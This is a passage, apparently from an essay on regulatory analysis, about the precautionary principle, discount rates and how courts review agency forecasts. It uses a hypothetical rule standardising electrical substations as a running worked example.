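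The same reasoning applies to the substation rule. If the agency rejects it, customers lose $300 million in benefits. At one death for every $15 million lost, a figure Sunstein takes from one of the more careful studies, that loss would cause 20 deaths. Nobody could identify the 20 people, and the estimate is old and contested. But if precaution applies to speculative harms, it must apply to this one too, even though it counts in favour of the rule.

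Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. He links this habit partly to probability neglect, which means focusing on how bad an outcome is and forgetting how unlikely it is. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* points out that avoiding nuclear power or hydrogen also carries major risks, because these technologies could help limit climate change. It concludes that the main question is which choice would actually be precautionary.

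### Replies to the objection

Sandin and colleagues reply that no authoritative statement of the precautionary principle requires precaution without any particular evidence of a hazard. They also argue that the problem of countervailing risks comes from framing the decision too narrowly. If banning pesticides leads to crop failure and famine, an analyst who considers only the harm from pesticides will reach a bad decision under any rule, including expected value. They advise applying the principle to the precautions as well.

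This is good advice, but a regulator cannot use it to decide what to do when both the activity and the precaution fail the test. Steel makes this point against those who hope that a minimum standard of evidence will solve the problem. If the harms of the precaution also meet the standard, the principle counts both for and against taking the precaution. Under his consistency rule, that version of the principle cannot justify the precaution, so the regulator has to look for a different remedy or a different version of the principle.

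The choice between versions of the precautionary principle can decide the outcome. An agency might face a possible $100 billion loss if it adopts a rule, with a plausible mechanism but no precedent, and a possible $1 billion loss if it doesn't, with several precedents. A version that covers only losses above $50 billion and requires only a plausible mechanism counts against adopting the rule. A version that covers losses above $500 million but requires precedents counts against rejecting it. Steel wants analysts to choose between versions by looking closely at the particular case, and to avoid those that turn uncertainty into paralysis. Avoiding paralysis doesn't rule out either version here, because each is consistent by itself and gives a definite answer.

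Martin Peterson, who had co-written the 2002 defence, argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent. His theorem shows that a minimal version of it contradicts the combination of three other conditions on rational choice. One of them, the Archimedean condition, says that a better chance of an ordinary good outcome can always be balanced by some change in the chance of a fatal one. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, answers that people who accept precaution reject this trade from the start, so the contradiction should not surprise them. He also objects that Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose one way of repairing a nuclear plant kills the crew in one situation, which has a 20% chance of occurring, and another kills them in any of five situations, each with a 10% chance. Peterson's version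 can favour the second method, although its total chance of killing the crew is 50%. Boyer-Kassem claims to have shown only that Peterson's argument fails, not that the principle is coherent.

### Plausibility before severity

It seems reasonable to require less evidence before taking precautions against a worse harm. Carter and Peterson imagine an experimental reactor that might melt down and kill ten people in one case and ten billion in another. Few people would insist on equally strong evidence in both cases. But if the required evidence keeps falling as the harm grows, anyone can make a scenario qualify for precaution by making its outcome worse, as Pascal's mugger did by raising his offer.

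Defenders of precaution can avoid this by applying the tests in a fixed order:

1. Decide whether the evidence makes the harm a realistic possibility. If it does not, precaution does not apply, however terrible the harm would be.
2. If it does, consider severity. The worse the harm, the less further evidence is needed to justify a given remedy, and the burden of proof may move to those who want the activity.
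3. Choose a remedy in proportion to the threat.

The first step is the de minimis requirement, named after the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. The fear that 5G phone networks damage health fails this step, however many people are exposed, because it has no credible scientific basis. Fears about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space might pass. If there are good scientific grounds for expecting serious side effects, even limited evidence could be enough to block the technology.

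As Sandin and colleagues point out, an agency applying the plausibility requirement only has to know whether the probability of harm is below some limit, not the exact probability. Useful evidence includes a well-understood mechanism, independent lines of research that agree, agreement among informed experts, and precedents. Where the probabilities are well measured, the agency can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the precautionary principle adds little.

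The second step requires judging how severe the harm is, and Carter and Peterson ask whose judgment should count. A regulator may see the loss of a salmon species as grave while a construction company does not, so they would demand different amounts of evidence. Steglich-Petersen answers in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* that politics already has to settle such conflicts for any rule that weighs costs and values. That seems right for the substation case, where the two sides agree on a loss of $100 billion but disagree about the evidence.

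### When the evidence for a probability is itself weak

The de minimis requirement faces a harder problem when the probability is itself doubtful. Carter and Peterson describe a substance with an estimated one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion. This calculation makes the substance appear safer the less we trust the low estimate, which is plainly wrong.

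Setting separate limits for a harm's probability and for confidence in that estimate also gives odd results. A risk just under the probability limit could be dismissed if confidence in the estimate is just high enough, while a far smaller risk would remain a concern if confidence in its estimate were slightly too low.

Another option is to calculate the chance that the substance is safe. Multiplying 1% by a figure just below 100% puts that chance at about 1%, so doubt now makes the substance look more dangerous. Carter and Peterson consider the switch to calculating safety arbitrary. Steglich-Petersen defends it, arguing that the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who say an activity is safe. Carter and Peterson reply that a burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, but not how to combine it.

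The disagreement becomes clearer if we write out what happens when the estimate is wrong. Let p be the estimated probability of harm, c the confidence that the estimate is right, and q the probability of harm if it is wrong. Then

P(harm) = c × p + (1 − c) × q.

Simple multiplication leaves out the second term, which amounts to assuming that a wrong estimate means no harm (q = 0), while calculating the chance of safety in the same way amounts to assuming that it means certain harm (q = 1). Neither assumption is reasonable in general. Steglich-Petersen gives an example in which it isn't obvious whether doubt raises or lowers the risk. A forecast shows an 80% chance of thunderstorms, but there is a 50% chance that it is for another city. The doubt raises the risk of local storms only if they are more than 80% likely when the forecast is for the other city.

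A defender of precaution might reply that multiplication is correct if the analyst fixes the outcome at the worst realistic case. Suppose climate models suggest that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century. Doubts about the models may justify preparing for two metres, so more uncertainty leads to more caution. But once two metres is the worst realistic case, we should take it less seriously if the evidence for it is weaker.

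This reply works for alarming evidence. Suppose comparisons with other industries give the blackout scenario a probability of 6.25%, and the analyst has 20% confidence in them and would otherwise put the probability at 0.1%. The formula gives 1.33%, and multiplication gives 1.25%, which is close enough. But suppose the agency's consultant puts the probability at one in a million, and the analyst has 20% confidence in that estimate and thinks the probability is 1% if the consultant is wrong. The formula gives 0.8%, while multiplication gives one in five million, which is 40,000 times too low. Both calculations concern the same blackout, so keeping the outcome fixed does not solve the problem.

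The reply also assumes that the analyst has already settled on the worst realistic case. Moving from one metre to two required a judgment about how far to trust the models, which is the judgment we must explain to solve the puzzle. In practice the analyst needs some evidence about q, such as how often similar substances or designs have turned out to be dangerous, because without it the result depends on another guess.

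### Catastrophic and irreversible harms

Sunstein has also proposed narrower principles. He supports giving special attention to the worst case for catastrophic harms, and paying something to keep the option of preventing irreversible harms later. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) builds on the proposal for catastrophes and explains why their probabilities are hard to estimate. Extreme events are rare, so the data seldom include any. In systems with feedback, a small change can also have a very large effect, as when a slight increase in volume makes a loudspeaker shriek.

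Farber would ask decision-makers for the best case plausible enough to consider, the worst such case, and how much weight to give the worst. If that weight is α, an option's score is

α × value in the worst case + (1 − α) × value in the best case.

Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, this one also guards against losing a large possible benefit, so the plausibility test has to apply to benefits as well as harms.

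It is debatable whether the blackout would count as a catastrophe. A $100 billion loss is severe, but a large country could recover from it. Losing the rival designs and the engineers who understand them would be harder to reverse, and it would happen decades before the blackout. The principle for irreversible harms therefore applies most directly to that earlier loss.

### The blackout scenario and its opposite

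To pass the plausibility test, the objector needs a different kind of evidence for each step of the scenario.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all utilities adopt the common design | The rule's legal force, replacement schedules, adoption of earlier standards | Broad exemptions, or old equipment that stays in use |
| Rival designs and expertise disappear | What happened to suppliers and training after other industries standardised | Makers of rival designs that still sell abroad |
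| A flaw goes unnoticed for decades | Long-hidden flaws in similar equipment, and gaps in current testing | Independent tests that reliably find such flaws |
| The flaw causes a national blackout | Engineering models of how a failure spreads, and records of past blackouts | Barriers that contain a failure within one region |

The agency could observe the first step within years of passing the rule, and could study the second in other industries. It would have to rely on looser comparisons for the third, because nobody can inspect a flaw that has not been found. Engineers can model the fourth, but they cannot use a model to show that the failure will come in year 60. The objector would do better to claim only that a failure could happen at some point after the expertise has gone.

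Because the four chances multiply, the whole scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. If the agency set the limit for the whole scenario at 1%, the steps would have to average about 32%. The engineers' range of 0.16% to 6.25% spans that limit, so whether the agency admits the scenario again depends on the burden of proof.

Supporters of the rule can tell a story of the same kind. Without a common design, utilities keep using many incompatible ones. Some manufacturers close, and spare parts for their equipment run out. Decades later, a severe storm damages hundreds of substations at once. Crews cannot move parts from one region to another, the blackout lasts for months, and the country loses $100 billion. They could cite discontinued products, storm records and past repair times. Their first step may be better supported than the objector's, since it only requires utilities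 to continue what they already do.

If the agency admits this scenario too, a strong precautionary principle forbids both adopting and rejecting the rule. Admitting it also greatly changes the result of Farber's method. With only the objector's scenario, the rule is worth between −$5.95 billion and $140 million before discounting, and it beats rejection only if the worst case gets less than about 2.3% of the weight. If the opposite scenario has the same range of probabilities and the rule would prevent the whole loss, including it makes the rule worth between −$5.79 billion and $6.39 billion. The rule then beats rejection as long as the worst case gets less than about 52% of the weight.

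An agency that asks an AI advisor for dangers of the rule should therefore also ask for dangers of rejecting it, and require the same standard of evidence for both. It may then find a remedy that neither scenario rules out. For example, the agency could standardise the connections and spare parts but require at least two independently designed control systems. Crews could still exchange parts after a storm, and a flaw in one system would be less likely to disable the whole country. This design would probably lose some of the $300 million in benefits, and the agency would have to check whether it creates serious risks of its own.

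## What discounting does to distant effects, and what it cannot do

The rule's $300 million of measured benefits is already in present value, but the blackout in the substation case is sixty years away, so the agency has to discount the $100 billion loss before comparing the two. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future costs and benefits. Over sixty years, a 2% rate gives a present value almost eighteen times as large as a 7% rate does. Although discounting can shrink distant effects this much, it is not a substitute for judging whether the forecast is reliable.

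### Present value

A dollar that earns a return of r each year grows to (1 + r)ᵗ dollars after t years. A dollar due in year t is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ today, and for any future effect

present value = expected net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ.

Discounted at 3%, the blackout loss comes to $100 billion ÷ 5.89, or about $17 billion. A government that put aside $17 billion now and earned 3% a year above inflation would have enough to cover the loss when it came.

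The numerator of the present-value formula is an expected value, so it already includes the probability of the effect. An analyst who thinks a scenario is unlikely can lower the numerator, and one who thinks a distant dollar is worth less than a present one can raise the discount rate in the denominator. People confuse the two changes because both make the present value smaller.

### The Ramsey rule

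Many governments justify their discount rate with the Ramsey formula, which is based on a theory Frank Ramsey published in 1928. The formula gives a future pound less weight both because it comes later and because it will probably go to someone richer.

Suppose consumption per person grows by g each year, so that after t years people are (1 + g)ᵗ times as rich. Suppose also that the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, at a speed set by a number μ (economists call it the elasticity of marginal utility). If μ is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If μ is 1.25, it is worth about 42% as much. Finally, let δ be the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of future wellbeing simply because it is in the future. Compared with a pound today, a pound in year t is then worth

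(1 + δ)⁻ᵗ × (1 + g)⁻ᵘᵗ, with u standing for μ.

For small percentages this is almost the same as (1 + δ + μg)⁻ᵗ, so the discount rate is

r = δ + μg.

The UK finance ministry added a further term, L, for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force when the rate came up for review that year, used a δ of 0.5%, a μ of 1, growth of 2% and an L of 1%:

0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

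More than half of this rate comes from the assumption that people will be richer in the future. At 2% growth, they would be 3.3 times as rich in sixty years. If consumption instead shrank by 1% a year, μg would be −1%, and that term would make a future pound count for more. An analyst who applies the standard rate to a scenario that ends in economic collapse is therefore being inconsistent, because the rate assumes steady growth.

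### The UK review of 2026

In December 2025 the Treasury asked two economists, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review the rate in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects and regulations. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept δ at 0.5% but lowered growth to 1.5%, because the old 2% was an average for 1949 to 1999. They raised μ to 1.25, which is in the middle of the range they found plausible. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters. A small chance of a deep slump gives people a reason to save, since savings would be worth most in a slump, and this lowers the rate. The sum is now

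0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Freeman and Groom did not take this figure literally, because the formula is a simplification and its inputs are hard to measure. They compared it with a survey, the practice of other countries, and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which in June 2026 ranged from 1.7% for ten-year bonds to 2.2% for some longer ones. On that basis they settled on 2% for benefits without risk.

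They then added 1% for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A new road, for example, is used most when people are better off and an extra pound matters less to them. Estimates of this premium were about 0.5% from the welfare models, 1.9% from financial markets, and closer to 1% from survey answers. The resulting discount rate for ordinary projects is 3%.

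A stockpile of pandemic medicines has the opposite pattern, because it is most valuable when society is in trouble. For projects that protect against severe social disasters, the review recommends a premium of −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. Both rates fall at longer horizons.

| Years from now | Ordinary projects | Protection against social disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 2.5% | 1% |
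| 76 to 125 | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| After 125 | Explicit welfare analysis | Explicit welfare analysis |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. A loss in year 60 of an ordinary project is discounted at 3% for thirty years and at 2.5% for the other thirty.

For effects more than 125 years away, the analyst would stop using the schedule and study the effects on people's welfare directly. Freeman and Groom's reason is that errors in the discount rate compound. Using 2.5% instead of 3% raises the present value of a loss 60 years away by a third, but multiplies that of a loss 200 years away by 2.6. Over the periods that matter for nuclear waste, any ordinary rate reduces the present value of even an enormous harm to almost nothing. The Yucca Mountain standard avoids this by limiting the radiation dose in each year, with the same limit for every generation in the first 10,000 years.

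The chancellor confirmed the review's headline cut, from 3.5% to 3%, in that autumn's Budget and announced other changes to discounting, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. They did not accept the other three, so analysts should check the updated Green Book before using any of the review's other rates.

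### US rates since 2003

The US has changed its rates more abruptly. In 2003, OMB told agencies in Circular A-4 to calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate, based on the return on government bonds, approximated the rate at which people trade present consumption for future consumption. The 7% rate, meant for rules that mainly displace private investment, approximated the average pre-tax return on that investment. HM Treasury notes that the UK also used a rate based on private returns until 2003, when it switched to one based on social time preference.

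In November 2023 a revised circular replaced the 2003 version's two rates, 3% and 7%, with a default of 2%. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) argued that agencies had long undervalued policies with long-term benefits because the rates they used were high compared with recent economic data. The new rate was to follow a moving average of ten-year government bond yields. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

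An agency that applied this guidance to the blackout in 2022 would have reported a loss of about $17 billion at one discount rate and $1.7 billion at the other. With no new knowledge about substations, it would have reported $30 billion in 2024 and the first two figures again in late 2025.

### The blackout at each rate

The next table applies these rates to the $100 billion loss and then multiplies by the scenario's probability, 0.81% or 6.25%.

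| Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Expected loss, 30% per step | Expected loss, 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $810 million | $6.25 billion |
| 1.5%, then 1% (2026 review, disaster protection) | $47.5 billion | $384 million | $2.97 billion |
| 2% (US, 2023) | $30.5 billion | $247 million | $1.90 billion |
| 3%, then 2.5% (2026 review, ordinary projects) | $19.6 billion | $159 million | $1.23 billion |
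| 3% (US, 2003) | $17.0 billion | $137 million | $1.06 billion |
| 3.5%, then 3% (UK before the change) | $14.7 billion | $119 million | $917 million |
| 7% (US, 2003) | $1.7 billion | $14 million | $108 million |

For simplicity, the comparison keeps the rule's benefits at $300 million, although their present value would also depend on the discount rate. At 50% per step, the expected loss exceeds the benefits at every discount rate except 7%. At 30% per step, the benefits are larger at every rate except the one for disaster protection. An agency that used only 7% could adopt the rule without choosing between the two estimates, since even the higher one gives an expected loss of $108 million.

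The objector therefore has good reason to argue that rejecting the rule is a form of disaster protection. The review limits this category to severe risks to society as a whole, such as pandemics and the largest terrorist attacks, and requires the Treasury's consent. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a response from the IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, gives a wider list that includes flood defences and the resilience of critical infrastructure. That list seems to cover a national blackout. But a $100 billion loss is less than 1% of a year's consumption in a country the size of the US, so it would not by itself make society much poorer. To justify the lower rate, the objector would have to argue that such blackouts tend to come in times of war or economic collapse, and the objector's scenario contains nothing about that.

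### The dispute over pure time preference

The Ramsey formula for the discount rate includes a term that discounts later enjoyments simply because they come later. Ramsey himself called this practice "ethically indefensible" and thought it came from a weak imagination. Economists have disagreed about the term ever since, most famously in the argument between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate change.

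The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, set δ at 0.1%, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction. With a μ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, its discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used a δ of 1.5% and a μ of 2 in his climate model, which gives a rate of 5.5% if growth is 2%. The blackout loss would be worth $43 billion at Stern's rate and $4 billion at Nordhaus's.

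Nordhaus argued that the rate should match the returns people accept when they save and invest. If it is much lower, a government will put money into climate projects that would have done more for future people in other investments. To show what Stern's assumptions imply, he gave the example of a defect in the climate that will cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year, forever, starting in 2200. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth giving up about 56% of a year's world consumption today to remove the defect. With a δ of 1.5% and Stern's other assumptions unchanged, the figure would be about 0.3%.

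Defenders of a low δ reply that markets reflect how living people treat their own money, and that people born in 2200 take no part in them. They consider it unfair to give someone's suffering less weight because of when that person is born.

 Nordhaus's example is also less absurd than it looks, because most of the loss it counts comes from a cost that never ends.

HM Treasury tried to accommodate both sides in the UK guidance. For appraisals longer than fifty years, it told analysts to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, citing the Stern Review. This raises the blackout loss from $14.7 billion to $19.2 billion. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, asked the 2026 review to set δ at zero permanently. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5% and recommended dropping the second calculation. They proposed that analysts instead publish the undiscounted costs and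 benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. This prevents anyone from picking the rate that gives their preferred answer, although readers lose an easy way to see how much the answer depends on δ.

This dispute is mostly about what we owe to later generations, so more evidence about substations would not settle it. Two analysts could agree on every probability in the blackout scenario and still disagree about δ.

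### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be decades from now. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for more distant effects. Suppose the correct rate is either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. The analyst should average the present values calculated at each rate, which gives a different result from discounting at the average rate of 3%.

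| Years from now | Value of $1 at 1% | Value of $1 at 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.905 | $0.614 | $0.760 | 2.8% |
| 60 | $0.550 | $0.054 | $0.302 | 2.0% |
| 200 | $0.137 | $0.00006 | $0.068 | 1.4% |

After 200 years the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the result depends almost entirely on the 1% case.

Christian Gollier pointed out a puzzle in this argument. If the analyst instead averages the possible future values of a dollar invested today, the high rate has the most influence, and the single rate for year 60 in the same example would be nearly 4%. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by including how much an extra dollar is worth to people in each case. Both methods then agree, and the rate declines if the uncertainty is about something lasting.

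Freeman and Groom reached a similar conclusion from UK consumption data for 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too mild and brief to make the discount rate fall much. The possibility of a long era of slow growth makes it fall by about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, which is less than the previous guidance assumed.

If the uncertainty is about future growth, the discount rate for distant years should be lower. Uncertainty about whether a particular effect will occur belongs in the numerator, as a probability multiplied by the effect's value. Neither kind supports the common intuition that year 100 needs a higher rate because "anything could happen by then".

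### The dismal theorem

In 2009 Weitzman published a more troubling result he called the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, a pound guaranteed to arrive in the future has an infinite expected value, whatever the discount rate.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let μ be 2, so that an extra pound is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of a fall to a tenth is 1%, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. The contributions to the expected value of the pound are then

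1% × 100 = 1, 0.1% × 10,000 = 10, 0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100,

and so on without limit. If each further fall were a thousandth as likely as the one before, the contributions would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and would add up to only about 1.1. Everything depends on how quickly the probabilities of worse disasters shrink.

Weitzman argued that scarce data on extreme disasters give us reason to expect their probability to fall slowly as their severity increases. Even if future consumption follows a bell curve, someone who doesn't know how wide the curve is should give extreme outcomes more probability than any one bell curve would. A lack of evidence therefore increases the weight of the worst cases, which can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman avoided the infinite result by limiting how much society would pay to survive, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

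Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin. People don't act this way about the risk from asteroids, for instance. In his climate model, catastrophe also required several things to go wrong together, including a failure to change policy as the damage became clear.

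The reply is convincing against the infinite result, which resembles Pascal's mugging with a probability distribution in place of the mugger. It leaves a milder worry, that the few worst outcomes may dominate a calculation even though they are supported by the least evidence. Freeman and Groom's deduction of 0.5% for rare disasters is a modest, finite version of the same idea. The theorem does not apply to the blackout, because a loss of $100 billion would leave consumption far from zero.

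### Weak evidence and the discount rate

A higher discount rate shrinks effects according to how far off they are, regardless of the evidence for them. Suppose the agency's economist distrusts the blackout scenario and therefore raises the rate from 3% to 7%. The present value of the loss falls from $17 billion to $1.7 billion. Suppose the common design also contains a toxic material that the law requires utilities to remove in year 60, at a well-documented cost of $1 billion. The higher rate reduces the present value of that cost by the same proportion, from $170 million to $17 million. If a lobbyist claims, with no evidence, that the rule will cause a $1 billion loss next year, the higher rate reduces the present value of that loss only from $971 million to $935 million.

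Discounting adjusts for when an effect occurs, but not for the quality of the evidence. It reduces the documented cost by 90% and the effect claimed without evidence by less than 4%.

In a single case, an analyst can always find a discount rate that has the same effect as a lower probability. For example, the analyst could raise the rate from 3% to about 6.6%, which would give a 6.25% chance of a blackout in year 60 the same weight as a 0.81% chance at the original rate. But the same increase would be equivalent to lowering the probability to only 2.25% for a blackout in year 30, and to about 6% for one next year. The analyst would need a different rate for every date and scenario, so it would be simpler to write down the lower probability.

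Doubt about an estimate can also be a reason to increase the expected loss. An analyst who distrusts a very low probability, such as the consultant's one in a million for the blackout, may decide to raise it. Using a higher discount rate to account for that doubt would wrongly reduce the expected loss.

Forecasts do get worse the further ahead they look, but they don't all lose reliability at the same steady pace, so a penalty that grows each year is not a reasonable rule of thumb. Physicists can predict the decay of radioactive waste over thousands of years with more confidence than anyone can predict next year's technology. A single rate for both would be too harsh on the physics or too lenient on the technology.

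Freeman and Groom's first principle is that the discount rate should account only for timing and systematic risk, and that everything else belongs in the estimate of costs and benefits. Their treatment of health shows that moving an assumption out of the rate need not alter the result. The old guidance discounted health effects at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. An analyst gets almost the same present value by using 3.5% and letting the value of health rise by 2% a year, but the assumption about health is then visible and open to challenge. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) already handled over-optimistic forecasts in this way. It told analysts to raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits, using the errors of past projects as a guide.

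The second step in the blackout scenario, the disappearance of rival designs, needs a different tool. Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis for lock-in and other irreversible changes. This method puts a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. In the substation case, the agency could estimate the cost of keeping a second design in production for twenty years and compare it with the value of being able to switch if a flaw appeared.

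### The UK's catastrophe term

For years the UK discount rate contained an allowance for such doubts. HM Treasury described the 1% catastrophe term, L, as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from natural disasters unrelated to the project. The term also included a small premium for systematic risk. Freeman and Groom found that L was supposed to cover threats to human existence, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities".

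A constant yearly percentage suits one kind of doubt, which is whether an outside event will wipe out a project's effects. If the chance of such an event is the same every year, as in Tarsney's model, adding that chance to the discount rate reduces the value of the effects by about the right amount. Without L, and with the rest of the old schedule unchanged, the blackout loss would have been $26.3 billion instead of $14.7 billion.

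But the yearly chance differs from one effect to another. Utilities may well replace the common design within sixty years, after which its hidden flaw could do no harm, while buried nuclear waste does not become obsolete. The 1% term applied equally to both. An analyst who also lowered the blackout's probability to allow for new technology would have counted the same doubt twice.

Freeman and Groom recommend keeping the 1% but using it only as the premium for systematic risk. The chance of obsolescence would instead go into the estimate of each project's costs and benefits. For the substation rule, the agency would have to estimate how long control equipment usually stays in service and how often a replacement keeps the old design. Engineers have records relevant to both estimates, and a reviewer can check whether the agency used them fairly.

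## What official guidance and courts accept as evidence of future effects

An agency has to accept the blackout as a possible effect of the rule before it can discount the $100 billion loss. Government manuals and courts have their own tests for accepting an effect, and few of those tests specify a probability.

### Circular A-4

The main US manual is Circular A-4, OMB's instructions for writing a regulatory impact analysis. The 2003 version, which is in force again, asks for different things depending on how much the agency knows:

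- If the agency can estimate a range, it reports upper and lower bounds beside its central estimate.
- If scientists disagree too deeply for any defensible set of probabilities, it describes several plausible scenarios and the evidence for each.
- If it cannot put a number on an effect, it describes the effect and explains why. If the effect could matter, it also works out how large the effect would have to be to change the result.

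The agency must also state its assumptions clearly enough for a qualified outsider to follow the analysis, and show how the result changes under other plausible assumptions. With the engineers' range of 20% to 50% per step, the agency would report that the substation rule is worth between −$761 million and $273 million at a 3% discount rate, and between $192 million and $297 million at 7%.

Agencies must carry out a formal probability analysis for rules with an economic effect of more than $1 billion a year. OMB listed this requirement among the significant changes from its earlier guidance, and it can return a rule to an agency if the analysis is poor. A common method is to have a computer draw a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and record the spread of results. Where data are missing, the agency may use expert judgement.

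Suppose the agency did this for the blackout and treated every value from 20% to 50% as equally likely for each step. If the computer draws the four values separately, the scenario's average probability is 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. The expected loss at a 3% discount rate is then $255 million, and the rule passes. But engineers who are wrong about one step may be wrong in the same direction about all of them. If the computer draws one value and uses it for all four steps, the average probability is

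(0.5⁵ − 0.2⁵) ÷ (5 × 0.3) = 2.06%.

The expected loss rises to $350 million and the rule fails. Nobody has data on whether the engineers' errors are correlated, so the result depends on an assumption even with the most formal method in the circular.

The substation rule may not need this analysis. Its measured benefits are far below $1 billion a year, and only including the blackout could bring the total above that threshold. The agency would therefore have to judge the blackout scenario before knowing how carefully it was required to study it.

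The circular comes closest to setting a threshold for which effects to analyze in its advice on side effects. Agencies should list them, but "highly speculative or minor consequences may not be worth the formal analysis". The circular does not define "highly speculative", but it requires the same quality of evidence for side effects, beneficial or harmful, as for a rule's direct costs and benefits.

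Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) criticises OMB's guidance on deep uncertainty as vague and perhaps already out of date in 2003. But it concedes that decision scientists have no agreed method for analysing uncertain catastrophes, such as those climate tipping points could cause.

The 2023 version still emphasized ranges and disclosure. It lowered the discount rate and gave agencies more room to count effects outside the US and to allow for risk aversion, which is people's willingness to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a gamble. Allowing for risk aversion would have given a rare $100 billion loss some extra weight, though probably not much if the whole country shared the loss.

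### British and European guidance

Britain's Green Book now warns officials against relying on a single number. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) explains that, under the February 2026 edition, officials should not reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) falls below a cutoff. A proposal with a ratio under one can still be good value if it has large benefits that can't be valued in money. Proposals with low ratios should still get rigorous scrutiny, and decision makers must consider the full range of effects and risks.

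The same reasoning applies to costs. An official could describe the blackout in words, leave the $300 million unchanged in the table, and still advise against the rule. But the Treasury's summary gives no method for weighing effects described in words, so two officials could read the same table and give opposite advice.

Under the European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines, officials first list a proposal's possible economic, social and environmental effects, then select the significant ones for closer study, partly by their expected size. They quantify these effects where they can, and an internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the draft assessment.

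The toolbox that accompanies the guidelines also recommends strategic foresight, in which officials imagine several futures and ask whether a policy would still work in each. The agency could therefore legitimately use the blackout scenario without assigning it a probability, by asking which version of the rule would do least badly if the common design turned out to have a flaw. It could not use the exercise to calculate an expected loss.

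### How US courts review predictions

People harmed by a US agency's rule can often challenge it in court as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges then ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem, and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the decision. They do not decide whether the agency's forecast is correct.

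The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The US traffic safety agency dropped the rule in 1981. It expected manufacturers to choose automatic belts that owners could detach, and said it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use. The Supreme Court found these reasons inadequate. The agency had not considered simply requiring airbags, and it had paid too little attention to inertia, since an automatic belt stays in use until someone takes the trouble to detach it. The Court held that an agency may act under uncertainty but may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" to justify its actions.

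In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a forecast that nobody could check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation after the repository closed. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, but it had overstated other releases and thought the remaining uncertainty too small to affect a licence. The Court held that judges should generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

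Judges therefore defer most to agencies where the evidence is weakest. This is understandable, because judges know less about nuclear waste than the Commission does. But it also means that courts could uphold opposite predictions, such as one agency's forecast of a blackout and another's forecast of none.

An agency doesn't have to fill every gap in the data. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the US Supreme Court let the FCC relax its limits on media ownership, although the FCC had little evidence about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The FCC had asked the public for better evidence and received almost none. The Court held that the FCC had no general duty to commission its own studies.

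Courts defer less to an agency that treats costs and benefits differently. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006, it gave the reduction in carbon dioxide a value of zero because published estimates varied widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The agency had put money values on other uncertain effects, and the court held that the value of lower emissions was "certainly not zero". In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on electing company directors, partly because the agency had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it couldn't.

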